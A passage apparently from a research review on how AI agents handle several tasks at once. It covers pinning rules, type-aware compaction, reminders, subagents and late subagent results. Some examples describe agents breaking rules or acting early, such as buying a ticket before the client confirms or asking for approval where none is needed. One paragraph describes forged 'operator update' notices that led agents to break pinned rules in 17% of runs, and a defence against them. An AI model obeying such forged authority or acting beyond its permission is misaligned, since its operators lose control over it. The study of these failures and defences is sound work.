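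The method didn't make agents too cautious. With it, they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing someone inside the company when the rule banned outside email. They completed 90% when the rule stayed in its original place in the full context.

Pinning is weaker against someone who pretends to have the authority to change the rules. When agents received a forged notice that an operator's update had replaced the pinned rules, they broke those rules in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from the conversation reduced this to 10%. The workshop's owner needs to be able to change a rule, but a stranger could pretend to be the owner in an email. Chen suggests accepting changes only through a separate channel that incoming text can't imitate.

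A pinned rule could also affect the wrong task. If "ask before deleting anything" is always in view, the agent may start asking for approval in its other tasks. Chen's tests didn't cover this. A harness could label each pinned rule with the name of its task.

The harness can only pin rules it recognises. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore have a language model sort everything in an agent's instructions into five types: rules, procedures, facts, preferences and past events. Their compaction method keeps rules and procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and shortens or drops past events. A program then checks the summary for missing rules and restores them, or flags the summary as unsafe if they don't fit.

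When the text had to shrink to a half, a quarter and a tenth of its length, this method kept 100%, 95% and 80% of the rules. Claude Code's compaction prompt kept 53%, 39% and 24%. After five rounds of halving, this method kept 96% of the rules and Claude Code's prompt kept 10%.

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the test checks only whether the agent keeps the rules that the classifier identified. If the classifier misses a rule, the agent may lose it without any effect on the score. Many safety-critical statements don't look like rules. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" reads as a fact, but an agent that loses it may recommend a dangerous drug. When Zerhoudi and colleagues asked a model to sort such statements by type, it recognised 62% of them as rules. It recognised 90% when they asked whether removing the statement could make some action unsafe.

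The effect on what agents did was smaller. In 200 medical scenarios, agents took the right action 97.0% of the time with the type-aware method, 92.5% with an ordinary summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 98.0% when the harness cut the text short. The type-aware method had a clearer advantage in a test of airline customer service, where agents completed 26.5% of tasks with it, 15.4% with the shortened policy, and 34.2% with the full one.

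Protecting rules leaves less room for everything else. When text was cut to half its length, the type-aware method kept about half of the facts and half of the preferences, while three simpler methods kept 64% to 75% of the facts and 63% to 78% of the preferences. An agent with several jobs may need the dropped facts, such as the May deadline that affects the oak delivery.

### To-do lists and reminders

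Liu and Gabriel tested two aids in PM-Bench, the simulated week of postponed actions. The first was a to-do list that recorded each intention, its expected time or cue, and whether it was done. This should help if agents act at the wrong time because they lose track of what they meant to do. The second was a set of reminders to consider checking the clock, email and other sources of information, which should help if agents miss cues because they don't look for them. The reminders did not include what was due.

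The last column below is the average set-F1 score of the eight models. The other columns are averages per model, and the number of due actions taken is an estimate from the published totals.

| Aid | Due actions taken (of 81) | Unwanted actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 25 | 60.0% |
| To-do list | 45 | 17 | 62.8% |
| Reminders that the agent can switch on | 50 | 22 | 65.1% |
| Automatic reminder every 60 minutes | 47 | 53 | 56.6% |
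| Automatic reminder every 30 minutes | 49 | 61 | 57.8% |

The to-do list reduced the agents' unwanted actions but didn't help them take more of the actions that were due, which suggests that forgetting the intention wasn't the main reason they missed those actions. Automatic reminders led to a few more due actions and many more unwanted ones. For the workshop, an agent with reminders could remember to buy the ticket but buy it before the client has confirmed.

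The advantage of optional reminders depends heavily on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with them. Without that model, the averages are 62.6% with no aid, 64.1% with optional reminders and 65.0% with the to-do list, so neither the list nor the optional reminders is clearly better. Two of the stronger models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large, did best with no aid.

Ordinary software may handle some of the task management better than the model does. In AOS-Bench, a program that kept two tasks open at a time did about as well as GLM-5.3 did when it managed the tasks itself. A program could also wake the workshop's agent when the client's email arrives, instead of relying on the agent to check for it.

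### Does one subagent per task remove the problem?

Giving each task its own subagent should largely prevent confusion between tasks, because a subagent never sees the other tasks' conversations. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a user asked a side question and added "do not modify business code". The agent sometimes applied this instruction to another task in the same session that required changing the code, and it succeeded in only 33.3% of such cases. The set of cases was small, but it is some of the most direct evidence that an instruction can carry over from one open task to another. Prompting the agent to use subagents raised its success to only 41.7%. The prompt left the decision to the agent, so this doesn't show how well strict separation would work.

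Separation also makes the main agent responsible for passing on the rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a similar problem by splitting 200 sets of agent instructions into parts. When they split by topic, 40% of the sets had at least one part that lacked a rule that applied to its contents. Copying each rule into every part it applied to eliminated the problem and lengthened the text by 14.5% on average. More than half the sets needed no copying, but the worst one more than tripled in length.

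The subagents' work may then conflict. Tian and colleagues tested subagents on ten pairs of overlapping coding requests. Working in separate copies of the project, the subagents solved 90% of the pairs, but only 33.3% still worked after the system combined their changes. When the requests changed different parts of the code, 80% still worked, so the overlap probably caused much of the drop. The workshop could have the same problem if one subagent scheduled a supplier call during a flight that another had booked for the owner.

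A trial merge raised the success rate to 63.3%. Before changing the main version, the system combined the work in a separate copy, showed the agent what the other agent had been trying to do, and tested the result. Results varied a lot between runs. In the first of three runs, the success rate rose from 10% to 80%.

Using subagents can increase or reduce token use. In Tian and colleagues' test, a coordinator that read every message and wrote briefs for subagents used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single session. Their system, ClonAct, sends each message directly to the right context without writing a brief. With trial merges, it solved as many pairs as the coordinator and used 45.9% fewer prompt tokens. In *RobotUse* (2026), subagents that handled parts of a robot's task used about a fifth as many tokens as a single agent, probably because the single agent had to reread a long conversation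 at every step. The subagents succeeded in 54 of 120 attempts and the single agent in 49, a difference that could be due to chance.

Complete isolation can also keep useful findings from reaching the agents that need them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes pairs of agents that worked from a shared record. When the researchers replaced the record with direct messages, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on command-line tasks fell by 3.0 percentage points. They say this happened because messages don't build up into a record that agents can revisit and correct.

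Adding subagents doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. Liu and Gabriel gave a coordinator three subagents that each watched for different signals. Across the eight models, these teams checked for information 1,661 times, compared with 106 times for single agents. Yet their average score was only 45.2%, and they took fewer of the actions that were due than agents working alone. The coordinators evidently had trouble using the subagents' findings to take the right action at the right time.

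### Results that arrive late, twice or not at all

When a main agent keeps working while its subagents run, a subagent's result may no longer fit by the time it arrives. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks of this kind. A controller held each result until the main agent reached a chosen point, so that every agent faced a similar situation. The table shows the eight kinds of result and the average score for the agents' responses.

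| What happens | Example | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable result arrives late | An invoice's details arrive after the agent has checked the summary table | 29.1 |
| A result is out of date | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
| Results conflict | New evidence about a slow database contradicts the agent's diagnosis | 31.2 |
| A result arrives twice | A subagent's completion message appears again | 8.6 |
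| A partial result comes first | Separate columns arrive before the merged spreadsheet | 21.3 |
| A subagent fails | A delivery subagent declines its order | 12.2 |
| The scope changes | Music planned for one slide has to play across several | 57.5 |
| A key result is delayed | A diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run | 60.7 |

Each response gets up to four marks between 0 and 1: for making the necessary changes, keeping work that is still valid, avoiding forbidden changes, and repeating the necessary checks. P is the average of the marks that apply, and Q measures whether the final result is right. The score is

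100 × (P + Q) / 2

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was revising a research proposal when late requirements about speed and memory arrived. It added them (1) and kept the original goals (1), but never properly checked the revision (0). There were no forbidden changes to avoid, so P was the average of these three scores, 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3.

Overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Scripted reference responses scored at least 96, so the situations were manageable. The low score for repeated messages is surprising, since the agent usually has to do little more than avoid repeating the work. The score may be low partly because an agent got zero if it ended its run before the result arrived. Each kind of result also came with different tasks, so the table doesn't reliably show which kind is hardest.

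Zeng and colleagues also ran the same tasks with all results delivered together, after every subagent had stopped. The agents completed 29.7% of tasks this way, compared with 26.0% when results arrived one by one. All nine agents improved, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. In one run with separate delivery, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held a plan that the task required, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. Waiting would have prevented this, but it also stops the main agent from using early results. Even when they waited, the agents failed about 70% of the tasks, so the timing of results explains only a small part of their failures.

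Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result raised their response scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the agents followed this instruction. If the agents did, failing to replan can't have been their main problem.

In all these tasks, the subagents worked on parts of one job. The main agent might handle three unrelated jobs better, because their results would need less combining. The experiment also had no version without subagents, so it can't show whether using them helped overall.

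### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only the current task's history | Interference from other tasks | Interrupted agents completed 11.0 and 3.5 points more (Chang and colleagues) | Extra model calls; may hide useful facts |
| Add a record of the task's state | Lost requirements and progress | A further 4.5 and 2.0 points (Chang and colleagues) | Extra model calls to keep it current |
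| Planning, layered memory and separate contexts | Full context and mixed-up tasks | Two completed tasks became four, out of 46 (Jaye and colleagues) | Complex; no separate test of each part |
| Stored examples of success | Unfamiliar tasks, with or without juggling | Four completed tasks became seven (Jaye and colleagues) | Needs earlier successes |
| Pin rules | Rules lost in compaction | Violations fell from 30% to 0% (Chen) | About 47 tokens per rule; forged updates can defeat it |
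| Compact by type | Rules lost in compaction | 96% of rules left after five rounds, compared with 10% (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | Misses some rules; loses more facts and preferences |
| To-do list | Actions at the wrong time | Score rose from 60.0% to 62.8% (Liu and Gabriel) | Catches no more due actions |
| Automatic reminders | Missed cues | Score fell from 60.0% to 57.8% or lower (Liu and Gabriel) | More than twice as many unwanted actions |
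| Subagents with a trial merge | Mixed-up tasks and conflicting changes | Success after merging rose from 33.3% to 63.3% (Tian and colleagues) | Extra testing; rules can go missing from briefs |
| Wait for all subagents' results | Mishandled late results | Task success was 29.7%, compared with 26.0% (Zeng and colleagues) | The main agent can't use early results |
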